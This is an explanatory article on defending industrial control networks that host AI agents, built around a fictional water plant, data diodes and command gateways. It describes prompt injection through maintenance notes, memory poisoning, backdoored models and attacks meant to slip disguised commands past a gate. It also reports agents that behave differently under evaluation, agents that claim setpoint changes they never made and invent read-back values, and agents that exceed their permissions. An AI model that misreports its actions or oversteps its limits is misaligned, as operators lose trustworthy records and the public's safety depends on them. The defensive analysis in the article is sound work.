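# Layered security for AI agents in industrial control networks: zones, protected commands, behavioural monitoring and tamper-evident logs

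## Industrial networks, AI agents and the idea of layered defence

Operational technology (OT) consists of computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as production-line controllers or the systems that run the pumps at a waterworks. OT once ran on isolated networks with its own protocols and hardware. Operators have since connected much of it to their business systems, and some are beginning to connect AI agents as well. An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can query a database, draft a work order or, if it has been given the means, change how a machine runs.

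Attackers may hijack such an agent, so it needs protection, and it may do damage through its own mistakes, so the equipment needs protection from it. Security engineers respond with layered defence, placing several different safeguards between the agent and the machinery so that the failure of one is not enough to cause harm. They still disagree about how close to the machinery an agent should be allowed.

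### The control loop

A fictional water plant disinfects river water with chlorine. An analyser in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed, fast cycle. The PLC compares the reading with its setpoint, or target value, here 1.2 milligrams per litre. It speeds up the dosing pump if the reading is low and slows it down if the reading is high. The new dose changes the chlorine level, the analyser takes another reading, and the cycle repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same arrangement in general terms as a sensor, a controller and an actuator (here, the pump) acting on a physical process. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide in January 2026,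 but the 2023 edition is the current final text.

A person supervises the loop through an operator screen, called a human-machine interface, which shows present and past values and lets the operator change the setpoint. The screen is also a weak spot. NIST's list of possible incidents includes false information sent to operators, either to hide an unauthorised change or to provoke a wrong reaction.

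Control loops can be nested, with the variable in one loop determining the setpoint of another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Software that picks the chlorine setpoint is in effect an outer loop around the PLC. An LLM that takes several seconds to answer would be poorly suited to controlling the pump's speed, but it could easily supply a new setpoint every hour. But a PLC that is working correctly will hold a dangerous setpoint as steadily as a safe one.

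For that reason, many hazardous processes have a safety instrumented system, a separate system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators. Traditionally it had no connection to the ordinary controls, though some newer designs let the two communicate. At the fictional plant, a second analyser and a simple relay stop the dosing pump if chlorine rises past a hard upper limit. They don't protect against too little chlorine, which stopping the pump would make worse.

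The loop is also why OT engineers and office IT staff rank their priorities differently. Office IT usually puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. In OT, NIST treats safety as the overarching priority, followed by integrity and availability, then confidentiality. If someone alters the plant's chlorine setpoint, or the PLC stops, people may drink unsafe water, which is a more serious harm than a leak of the plant's chlorine records.

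NIST holds that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable", which rules out many common office IT practices. Operators can't casually reboot a controller during a continuous process, and they often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Equipment stays in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers. Many older devices lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, so an obvious safeguard may be impossible to install on the device that most needs it.

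### Where AI sits in an industrial network

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network using the Purdue model, a stack of levels with the machinery at the bottom and the business at the top. In guidance issued with seven partner agencies in December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, sorted uses of AI by these levels. The table shows their examples beside the fictional plant's equipment.

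| Purdue level | What it contains | At the water plant | AI uses in the 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump | A source of data for training predictive models or identifying significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The dosing PLC | Small pre-trained models inside the controller, for local anomaly detection, load balancing or maintaining a known safe state |
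| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory control systems | The operator's screen | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | The plant historian | Predictive maintenance; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate systems | Maintenance records, email, billing | AI agents and LLMs for workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

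In the table, predictive machine learning trained for one narrow job generally appears at levels 0 to 3, while LLMs appear at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the lower levels. The table lists examples of established and potential uses, so it describes practice more than it prohibits uses. CISA and ASD's ACSC are more explicit about safety, saying that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and an LLM can fabricate a plausible but false reading or answer.

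NIST recommends placing a buffer network, the OT demilitarised zone (OT DMZ), between the business levels and the control network so that no traffic passes directly between them.

Purdue levels describe well where software runs, but rather poorly what it can affect. An LLM agent that recommends chlorine setpoints belongs at level 4, but it needs readings from the historian at level 3, and the setpoint it recommends takes effect in a PLC at level 1. Even if the model never leaves the office network, its output can reach the PLC, if only through an operator who accepts it.

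### What an agent is made of

The fictional plant's agent reads stored plant data from a copy of the historian, along with the maintenance notes that technicians type up after each visit, and proposes a chlorine setpoint for the hours ahead. On a hot day it might propose 1.4 milligrams per litre, because chlorine breaks down faster in warm water. The example does not specify what happens to the proposal next, because experts disagree on this point.

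The agent's core is a model that takes in text and produces text. The model's makers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can give different outputs. Ordinary software, often called scaffolding, assembles the input. It starts with standing instructions, for instance to keep the water safe and use no more chlorine than necessary, then adds recent readings, maintenance notes and whatever the agent has stored in its memory from earlier sessions. When the model's output names a tool, the scaffolding runs it, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The plant's agent has three tools: one queries the historian copy, one searches the notes and one submits a proposal. The agent also has credentials, the secret keys or tokens that other systems use to recognise it and decide what to allow it to do.

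Official definitions of an AI agent differ slightly. CISA and ASD's ACSC include some systems that combine other kinds of machine learning and contain no LLM. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), ASD's ACSC concentrates on LLM-based agents and lists the privileges an agent holds among its key attributes. Some US documents from autumn 2026 use the term "SI agent" (SI stands for super intelligence) for much the same thing, a generative model plus the scaffolding that gives it tools.

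The weak point in this design is that everything ends up in one stream of text. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes the proper order of authority as developer first, then operator, then user, with material from the environment last. A maintenance note belongs in that last category. But tool results typically go back into the model's input with no label showing how far to trust them, and most agents implicitly give such material high trust. Chu calls this failure "principal trust inversion" and traces every tool-layer attack in the survey back to it.

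### Four ways to a wrong setpoint

Suppose the agent's account submits a proposal to cut chlorine to 0.2 milligrams per litre. An outsider may have stolen the agent's credentials or taken over the server it runs on, and may be submitting proposals in the agent's name without any involvement from the model. ASD's ACSC points out that organisations make this easy when they leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them between agents or store them badly, and that the resulting audit records can look legitimate.

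Attackers now use AI to speed up ordinary intrusions. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) describes numerous US incidents, some at critical infrastructure organisations, in which attackers used LLM-driven toolkits to automate stages of a break-in. They used familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but with new speed and scale. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a test in the isolated OT laboratory of the consultancy Booz Allen. AI models went from a compromised perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and they met every objective in eight scenarios. The laboratory result doesn't predict how long an attack on a particular plant would take, but it suggests that human defenders might have very little time to respond.

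Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent treats as an instruction. The attacker does not need to break into the agent's server. At the water plant, a contractor with permission to file maintenance notes could add a line telling the agent to lower the setpoint and leave the change out of its summary. If the agent saves that line to its memory, a note filed in March can change a setpoint in June, and no single session will contain evidence of both events. Chu cites an attack called MINJA, which planted entries in agents' memories using only ordinary queries and succeeded in 98.2 per cent of injection attempts. A note could also contain a false fact instead of an instruction, such as a claim that the analyser reads too low, and an agent that never obeyed stray instructions could still act on it.

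The model or one of its tools may be corrupt. Someone may have tampered with the model's training so that a particular trigger sets off harmful behaviour. Chu notes that such a trigger can lie dormant for thousands of sessions and that standard safety training does not remove it. Corrupt tools are probably the more ordinary risk. Someone may, for instance, have inserted malicious code into an update of the tool that queries the historian. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an attacker compromises one low-risk tool used by a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, inherits all the agent's privileges and starts approving payments.

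The agent may also have made a mistake with no attacker involved. It may have invented a reading, or the river may have changed in ways that the model's training data did not cover. The agent may also have followed its instructions too literally. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. The plant's agent, told to save chlorine, might lower the setpoint a little each day because no reduction so far has set off an alarm. Testing helps less than one would hope, since the same agencies warn that LLM-based agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

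US agencies have begun to treat this last case as a separate category. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. Its examples include misuse of physical actuators. The definition excludes prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models, because in those cases somebody did give an instruction. A control incident originates in the AI system, unlike a cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers a May 2026 meeting at which stakeholders discussed both kinds of incident together: attacks on AI systems, and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

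The distinction matters because different causes need different fixes. Replacing a stolen key shuts out the thief but does not correct an agent that misjudges chlorine, and removing a poisoned note does not help if the model itself was poisoned. An operator who sees a proposal of 0.2 cannot immediately tell which of these has happened, so at least some of the defences have to work without knowledge of the cause.

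Chu argues formally that no single defence can cover everything. The survey divides an agent into seven layers, from the model's weights up to governance, and shows that a control which inspects only one layer adds nothing to the chance of detecting an attack confined to another. A filter on incoming text, for example, cannot detect a backdoor in the weights. The proof assumes that the attack leaves no trace in whatever the control inspects. This assumption is reasonable for many filters placed early in the chain, but less convincing for a check at the very end, because an attack on the plant's chlorine must eventually appear as a chlorine setpoint, whatever route it takes.

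### Defence in depth

The general strategy is called defence in depth, which NIST defines as layering security mechanisms so that the failure of any one has as little impact as possible. Its list for OT includes staff training, locked doors, separate accounts for the office and control networks, and systems that degrade gracefully. Defence in depth is different from duplicating equipment. A second dosing pump helps if a bearing wears out in the first, but not if a command stops both pumps, and NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack.

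Four controls matter most for an agent near industrial equipment. Network zones group assets with common security needs and confine traffic between the groups to controlled paths, or conduits. Authenticated and encrypted command channels let the receiving system reject commands that come from an unapproved sender or were altered in transit, and they keep outsiders from reading the traffic. Behavioural monitoring compares what the agent and the physical process are doing with what they normally do, or with what a model of the process predicts. Tamper-evident logs make later alteration or deletion of records detectable.

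These controls do different jobs at different times, and only some of them are barriers. Suppose the plant's treated water stands in a tank for four hours before it reaches the first household. A zone boundary that blocks a connection, or a PLC that rejects a forged command, prevents harm by acting before the chlorine level changes. Monitoring generally detects a problem that has already begun, so it protects the public only if the alarm sounds and somebody believes it and acts within the four hours. A log is useful only afterwards, when engineers have to work out which setpoints applied at what time, whose credentials submitted them, how much water to discard and whether the agent can go back into service. Making the log tamper-evident ensures that a deletion leaves a visible gap, but it does not stop an intruder from deleting entries. NIST, NSA and CISA divide the work similarly, placing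 technical controls under preparation, monitoring under detection and evidence collection under response.

The layers add protection only to the extent that they fail independently. A single fault or attack that defeats several layers at once, known as a common-cause failure, can leave four safeguards providing no more protection than one.

Layered safeguards also don't settle what the agent should be allowed to do. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents in IT environments only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Changing a chlorine setpoint would not normally count as such a task, unless the agent can only suggest the change. Many in the field conclude that agents should stay outside the control network, with data flowing out to them and a person deciding whether anything comes back. Others would let an agent act on equipment within fixed limits enforced by a command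 gateway. The gateway is deterministic software outside the AI model that checks each proposed action and forwards or refuses it. Advocates of zero trust, a design rule that checks each request and grants no access based on network location, start by assuming that an intruder is already inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) explains what that rule requires in plants with a lot of old equipment that can never go offline. The three views differ on how much authority an agent may have over equipment. At the water plant, a proposal of 1.4 milligrams per litre would wait on a screen for an operator to type it in under the first view, and go straight to the PLC under the second because it falls within the limits. Under the third, every proposal would have to pass a fresh check of who is asking and for what.

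## The case for keeping agents outside the control network

The most cautious of the three views lets an agent only read copies of plant data and advise people. This advisory-only agent has no account on any controller and no network path to one. The argument for this restriction is that no one can promise much about how an LLM agent will behave. If a strange proposal cannot reach the pump unless an operator acts on it, the operator can keep the water safe without knowing what caused the proposal.

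### What the agencies recommend

Official support for this view comes mainly from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). Its firmest warning is that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. The guidance favours designs that push data out of the control network "without granting persistent inbound access". It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when there is no human in the loop (a person who approves an action or can step in to stop it), because of concerns about safety and latency, the delay before a system responds.

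This falls short of a ban. "Limit" is weaker than "forbid", the guidance is voluntary, and CISA and ASD's ACSC also give advice on AI that actively updates control logic, recommending that safety thresholds or a second sensor prompt human intervention. "Safety" here means the physical safety of people and property, so a schedule for greasing pumps would probably fall outside the sentence about LLMs. A chlorine setpoint is harder to classify. An engineer might call it ordinary control because a separate relay provides the safety protection, but that relay guards only against too much chlorine, so choosing a low setpoint is a safety decision in practice.

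In May 2026 ASD's ACSC and its partners in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) issued stricter guidance on agents. They recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and tell organisations never to give them "broad or unrestricted access", especially to critical systems. The guidance covers IT environments and refers readers to the December guidance for governance in OT, so the low-risk rule does not formally cover a waterworks' control network. But it is easy to infer that the same limit should apply there, because a task too risky to give an agent in an office is hardly safer on a network that controls dosing pumps.

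Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the same agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also accept phased deployments in which an agent gains autonomy step by step. On that reading, an agent starts in an advisory role, and later evidence could justify giving it more autonomy.

General OT practice leads to much the same arrangement without any special rule for AI. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners, recommends that monitoring, analytics and business systems observe and analyse but have no direct control over OT assets. An agent that studies chlorine readings is an analytics system, so the recommendation applies to it whatever kind of model it contains.

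### One-way transfer, step by step

An operator can keep an agent out of the control network with a firewall, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in the firewall's software can change its rules (Story and den Besten, 2026, *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*). A data diode, also called a unidirectional gateway (NIST glossary, *Data Diode*), is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only, so it has no rules to change. It applies an old principle in computer security, the Biba integrity model, which holds that less trusted systems cannot corrupt a trusted system if it cannot receive information from them.

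At the water plant, a chlorine reading would travel to the agent like this:

1. **Data source.** The plant historian stores readings from the PLC, including chlorine level, pump speed and water temperature.
2. **Sending proxy.** A computer on the plant side collects new values from the historian, packs them into numbered packets and transmits them without waiting for a reply.
3. **Data diode.** A transmitter on the plant side sends the packets as light down an optical fibre to a receiver on the other side. Nothing on the receiving side can send light back.
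4. **Receiving proxy.** A second computer puts the packets in order, checks them for gaps and passes the values on.
5. **Replica.** A second historian, outside the control network, stores the copy. NCSC recommends placing it in the OT DMZ.
6. **Agent.** The agent logs in to the replica, reads what it needs and writes a proposal for the operator.

The hardware can be very simple. Story and den Besten built a diode from two converters that link copper network cable to fibre, with a fibre splitter between them. The parts cost about $70. They covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape. The sending converter would not start a connection unless it detected incoming light, so they used the splitter to feed some of its own signal back to it.

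The proxies are needed because most network traffic is two-way. Common industrial protocols such as Modbus/TCP run over TCP, in which one computer sends a request to open a session, the other replies and the first confirms. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives. A diode would block the reply to the first request, so the session would never open. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2021) describes the usual solution. The sending proxy imitates the distant server, completing the handshake with the plant device and acknowledging its data. The receiving proxy imitates the plant device, opens a separate session with the real server and does not forward anything the server sends back. An acknowledgement therefore confirms only that the data reached the sending proxy, and the plant device cannot detect whether the replica received it.

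Some data is lost, and the receiver cannot request it again as it normally would under TCP. Story and den Besten measured the losses by sending a billion random bits at a time through their diode, 10,000 times for each configuration. Netcat, a basic networking tool with no protection against loss, delivered 93.89 per cent of the transfers intact. In tests with their own minimal program on Linux, 99.99 per cent of the lost packets were lost because the receiving program read too slowly and its buffer overflowed. The losses also tended to come in clusters, so a spare copy sent immediately after the original could easily be lost with it.

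To guard against packet loss, Story and den Besten's program sends packets in batches of 100 and sends each batch twice, so that a run of up to 100 lost packets still leaves one good copy of each. None of 40,000 transfers on Linux failed with this method. Other programs use forward error correction, sending extra packets from which the receiver can calculate the missing ones. One of these, lidi, lost some transfers at its default setting, where the extra data came to 2 per cent of the original, and none at 50 per cent. Story and den Besten's program also sends a checksum, a short value computed from the whole transfer. The receiver computes its own and compares the two. If they differ, it can raise an alarm on its own side, but it cannot ask for the data again.

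A few chlorine readings a minute are a tiny load by comparison, so the plant could send each one several times. The bigger danger is probably a gap that nobody notices. If the receiving proxy stops at nine in the morning and the replica still shows 1.2 milligrams per litre as the latest value, the agent will base its advice on that old reading for the rest of the day. The replica needs to show when the plant took each reading, and the agent's scaffolding should block any proposal based on stale ones.

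### What the design stops and what gets through

With the diode in place, all four routes to a setpoint of 0.2 can produce only a line of text on an office screen. A thief with the agent's credentials can read the replica and submit false proposals, but cannot log in to anything on the plant side. A poisoned note or a corrupt tool can change what the agent writes but not what the pump does. An intruder who takes over the agent's server cannot search for the PLC over this link, because no packets travel toward the plant. This is a real advantage against automated attackers, whose persistence may well turn up a flaw in a firewall but cannot make a taped-over port transmit. In the Booz Allen laboratory test, Townsend reports, AI models adapted when something blocked them.

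The diode is also useful in an emergency. NCSC suggests that a site that has to isolate itself may be able to cut its other connections and leave the diode running, so that people outside can still see what the process is doing.

These measures protect only one link. NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction of data flow. If a vendor's remote-support line or a technician's infected laptop also reaches the control network, an attacker can bypass the diode.

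False data also passes outward as easily as true data. Suppose someone has tampered with the chlorine analyser so that it reads 0.3 too high. The PLC holds the reading at 1.2, so the true level is 0.9. The historian, the replica and the agent all receive 1.2, together with pump data suggesting that the water needs less chlorine than usual. An agent instructed to save chlorine might reasonably propose lowering the setpoint to 1.1, and if the operator accepts, the true level falls to 0.8. The diode also does nothing to prevent prompt injection through the maintenance notes, because they are already on the business network.

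The diode also does not keep the plant's data secret, since its purpose here is to send that data to a less trusted network. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan a more targeted attack on the process. That is one reason to export only the values or summaries the AI system requires. The plant's agent needs chlorine readings, but not network diagrams or the PLC's program.

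### The operator as the return path

In the diode design that Chan and Zhou describe, people relay any action the outside analysis recommends back to the plant. At the water plant, the operator reads the proposal and types it in. The operator is therefore the main defence against bad advice, but people do not always catch it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An operator who has seen 200 sensible proposals may only glance at the next one.

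CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of this danger, and add that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. Their guidance cites no study of how often operators accept wrong recommendations, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain. There is some evidence that the human fallback is already weak. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. That may be due to staffing as much as skill, and it is not evidence that AI caused the problem.

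A competent attacker would exploit the bias by getting the agent to propose a plausible number. Most operators would question a proposal of 0.2, but they might approve 1.0 if it came with a clear explanation citing cooler weather. The agencies suggest asking AI systems to document how they reached their outputs. This helps with ordinary mistakes but much less with prompt injection, because a poisoned note can shape the explanation as well as the number.

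The agencies' advice to train staff to check AI output against other sensors, or their own senses, is more promising. At the plant, the operator could test a water sample by hand before accepting any reduction, which would also expose the tampered analyser. The test is valuable because neither the agent nor anyone who has compromised it can influence the result. The agencies also suggest running an advisory system's recommendations through the site's existing change management process, so that a proposed setpoint gets the same review as any other change.

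People are still unreliable, but supporters of the advisory design can fairly argue that even a tired operator will catch some errors, and that an attack is slower if it has to wait for someone to type. A fixed software limit doesn't tire, but it would accept the proposed value of 1.0 if its range allowed it.

### Speed, cloud products and exceptions

The most obvious drawback is speed. Chan and Zhou value diodes for their strong isolation but find them too restrictive for some uses in a modern power grid, and they consider human feedback less than optimal. How much this matters depends on the process. Each setpoint the water plant's agent proposes is meant to last for hours, so a ten-minute wait for the operator wastes a little chlorine at most. Balancing thousands of car chargers against a changing electricity supply might require new decisions every few seconds, which is too fast for anyone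 to relay them by hand.

Supporters argue that many fast decisions don't need an agent. The PLC already handles the quickest ones, and small predictive models inside controllers can handle others, such as load balancing. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators to consider whether an established tool would do the job before trying a more complex AI system. But a narrow model cannot read maintenance notes or weigh an unusual combination of events, so the advisory design gives up the benefit of an agent when a decision needs both that breadth and speed.

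Price is no longer as simple an objection to data diodes as it was. Commercial models can cost more than $100,000, and Story and den Besten find them mostly in nuclear power plants and in government networks that handle classified information. Their $70 version shows that the basic hardware need not be expensive, but not that a waterworks should build its own. The Mac computers in their tests crashed repeatedly, in some runs after 35 to 71 hours of continuous sending, and vendors publish no reliability figures for comparison.

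Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A cloud service that only analyses readings can take them from the replica, but a product that also needs model updates or instructions from its vendor can't receive them through a diode that only lets data out. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers to ask whether the product can run on site, or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to negotiate the right to switch AI features off. A national grid company can probably insist on these terms, but a small waterworks may have to accept the cloud connection or go without the product.

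Each of these pressures tends to lead to a request for one small path back in. Chan and Zhou discuss proposals to add a reverse channel to a diode, and they doubt that the diode would keep its advantages over a firewall. NCSC uses the term "anti-pattern" for a pair of diodes, one in each direction, with software on the trusted side to process what arrives. Each diode still works as designed, but together they form a two-way link. Untrusted content can then reach software inside the plant, and a flaw in that software could let an attacker in.

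For sites that need traffic in both directions, NCSC points to cross-domain solutions, which combine several controls and, at a minimum, use hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content. Verifying structure makes it harder to send in an attack on the software, but it doesn't establish that the content is true, so a correctly formed message could still carry a setpoint of 0.2.

NCSC also asks for a written business case before anyone designs a new connection. It should state what the connection is for, what a compromise could do, which outside services the plant would come to depend on, and which senior person owns the risk. This slows exceptions down, but a good enough case will still get one approved. At the water plant, the manager is most likely to ask that the agent be allowed to send the PLC just one number, between 1.0 and 1.5. The operator goes home at six, so a proposal to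 raise the chlorine on a hot evening otherwise waits until morning.

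## The case for letting agents act within enforced limits

Some engineers would grant the manager's request, as long as the number passes through a command gateway whose limits the agent cannot change. They would not have to trust the model, because the gateway applies the same checks at all hours, even when the operator is tired, busy or at home. It would reject a proposal of 0.2 milligrams per litre whether the proposal came from a thief, a poisoned note or an honest mistake. If the gateway is the agent's only route to the equipment, the agent can do no more harm than the gateway permits, and engineers can work out that worst case in advance without understanding the model.

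### Who already lets agents act

The automation supplier Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes this unit as one of the most dynamic and energy-intensive parts of a gas plant. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. In its initial results, Yokogawa, which sells the system, reports 10 to 15 per cent less use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases), about 5 per cent less use of electricity and far fewer manual interventions.

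The Fadhili agents were trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Unlike language models, they work from process data rather than text, so malicious instructions in a maintenance note would not affect them. Their success is good evidence that a large operator will hand a difficult process to AI within existing safeguards, but it provides none about prompt injection.

Published trials with LLM agents use smaller equipment. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change settings on a plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant, which supplies very dry air to a test chamber, has commercial equipment and a PLC, and several research groups use it daily. In each run the agent could change one setpoint, either humidity between 3 and 7 per cent or supply-air temperature between 15 and 21 °C. The agents reached their target in 12 of 14 runs.

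Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, let an agent write and run recipes for a machine that coats glass with alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon a few nanometres thick. The agent could not command the vacuum system, which a separate PLC controlled. Two rounds of feedback from measurements cut the error in layer spacing from 20 per cent to 0.79 per cent. The assistant in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) only helps engineers write PLC programs for a small sorting machine. It has four levels of tool access, starting with text-only advice. An engineer has to trigger compilation, so the model's code cannot reach running machinery without an engineer's knowledge.

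Researchers who favour LLM agents in plant control usually want a gateway too. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) argues for such agents but describes deterministic fallbacks as critical for production use. Its tests covered only a single setpoint and abstract models of faults. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), an agent plans how to recover from a fault, and software checks each plan against operating limits, the physics of the process and the plant's interlocks, which are built-in rules that block unsafe actions. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the LLM no authority to execute anything. If the checking software rejects a proposal, a fallback that engineers designed in advance takes over.

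### Inside the command gateway

The idea of letting software act within enforced limits does not depend on LLMs. NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation, has a recommendation called NE 178, or Verification of Request. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, it covers how advice from optimisation software outside the control system can return to the plant in a highly automated way without endangering safety or availability. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA Verification of Request Concept*, describe the outside software as requesting a change, which the plant's own software can refuse.

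At the water plant, a gateway might handle a proposal like this:

1. The agent fills in a fixed form with a tag (the control system's name for one reading or setting), an action and a new value. The form has no free text for the gateway to interpret.
2. The gateway checks which account sent the form. A signature can also show that nobody altered it on the way.
3. It looks up the tag and action on a list. The agent may write the chlorine setpoint and nothing else, so a request to stop the pump fails here.
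4. It checks that the value lies within the permitted range.
5. It adds up all the changes made in the past hour and refuses a proposal that would take the total over the limit. A limit on each change alone would let ten small ones through.
6. It checks the state of the plant, including whether the pump is running and the analyser is in service. Joo and Kim's gateway also checks whether a person has recently changed a setting, so that the agent does not undo an operator's work.
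7. If a rule calls for approval, it holds the proposal until the operator answers or the time runs out.
8. It writes the new setpoint to the PLC.
9. It reads the setpoint back from the PLC and logs the result. It logs refusals too.

Reading back a machine's state after sending a command is easy to skip but important. In the system that Penkov and colleagues built, a successful reply meant only that the control software had accepted the command. The software accepted one wrongly formatted command and discarded it without logging anything, so a power supply that the sender believed was on stayed off. If the connection drops, the sender should also check the machine's state before trying again, because the machine may already have acted.

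The agent's own account is a poor substitute for the gateway's log. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with invented read-back values. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. Joo and Kim conclude that the log should be the record of what happened.

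### A hot evening at the water plant

Suppose the plant's engineers choose a setpoint range of 0.5 to 2.0 milligrams per litre, wider than the manager asked for, so that the same limits work all year. They also limit the change to 0.1 in any hour. At six on a hot evening, the setpoint is 1.2.

| Time | Current setpoint | Proposal | Gateway's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Accepted: within the range, and a change of 0.1 |
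| 18:20 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Refused: within the range, but the total change in the past hour would be 0.2 |
| 18:40 | 1.3 | 0.2 | Refused: below 0.5 |

The agent can propose 1.4 again at seven, and the gateway will then accept it. The rate limit has delayed the change by 40 minutes, which is short compared with the four hours the treated water stands in a tank.

With only a value limit, the gateway would have accepted a drop from 1.3 to 0.5 in a single step. The rate limit slows such a drop but does not prevent it. Suppose a poisoned note takes effect at seven instead, and the agent proposes 1.2, then 1.1 an hour later, and so on. It reaches 0.5 at two in the morning, after eight permitted changes. The engineers chose 0.5 for cold winter water, and on a night this warm the water may contain almost no chlorine by the time it reaches the last house.

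A cumulative limit would stop this gradual decrease. If the setpoint must stay within 0.3 of the last value an operator confirmed, here 1.2, the gateway refuses the step to 0.8 at eleven o'clock. The agent must not be able to change the reference value. If the limit were measured from the previous day's setpoint, the agent could lower the setpoint by 0.3 a day and reach the floor on the third day.

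Agents run into such limits even without an attacker. Joo and Kim's gateway refused 25 of 61 commands, nine of them because they exceeded the cumulative limit. Another 15 named a setpoint that the agent was not allowed to change in that run. Eleven of those 15 named the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature, so the agents were apparently following sensible engineering advice when they exceeded their permissions.

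A gateway can also simulate the effects of a proposed action before allowing it. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put an LLM agent in charge of purity targets for a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids. Every five minutes the agent proposed new targets, and the gateway ran a copy of the simulation 30 minutes forward to test them against nine limits. In six of ten runs without the gateway under one set of conditions, the agent began setting its target to whatever purity the column had drifted to.

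The gateway did not catch the start of this drift, because each early proposal looked safe for the next half-hour. When it finally intervened, it fell back on the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted. It also rejected the agent's late attempt to return to the correct value as physically infeasible. The gateway still reduced the near-worst accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77. A one-line clarification in the agent's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs, so the agent itself still needs careful design even with a gateway in place. Separate monitoring may also detect a slow drift that the limits allow.

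### Separation of duties under attack

A gateway applies separation of duties, an old accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures how well the rule works when the agent is hostile. In Jing's system, a planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval works once, and only for the exact bytes that the gate examined.

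Jing assumed that an attacker controlled everything the agent produced, and tested 117 attacks that disguised a forbidden command, for instance by writing a file path in an unusual form. Without a gate, 98.3 per cent succeeded. A simple gate with text-matching rules reduced this to 43.6 per cent, and the four-role design reduced it to 30.8 per cent. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts where a program can write, lowered it to 7.7 per cent. As Jing acknowledges, much of the protection came from the sandbox rather than from the division of roles.

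The 7.7 per cent comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. In real runs against the sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6 per cent) took effect, but the model had not predicted that any of those five would succeed. In the main test, Jing treated every referral to a person as an approval by the agent, so the figures include no benefit from human review.

The system failed to complete 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The sandbox, not the gate, blocked all six, because its writable area was smaller than the one the gate allowed.

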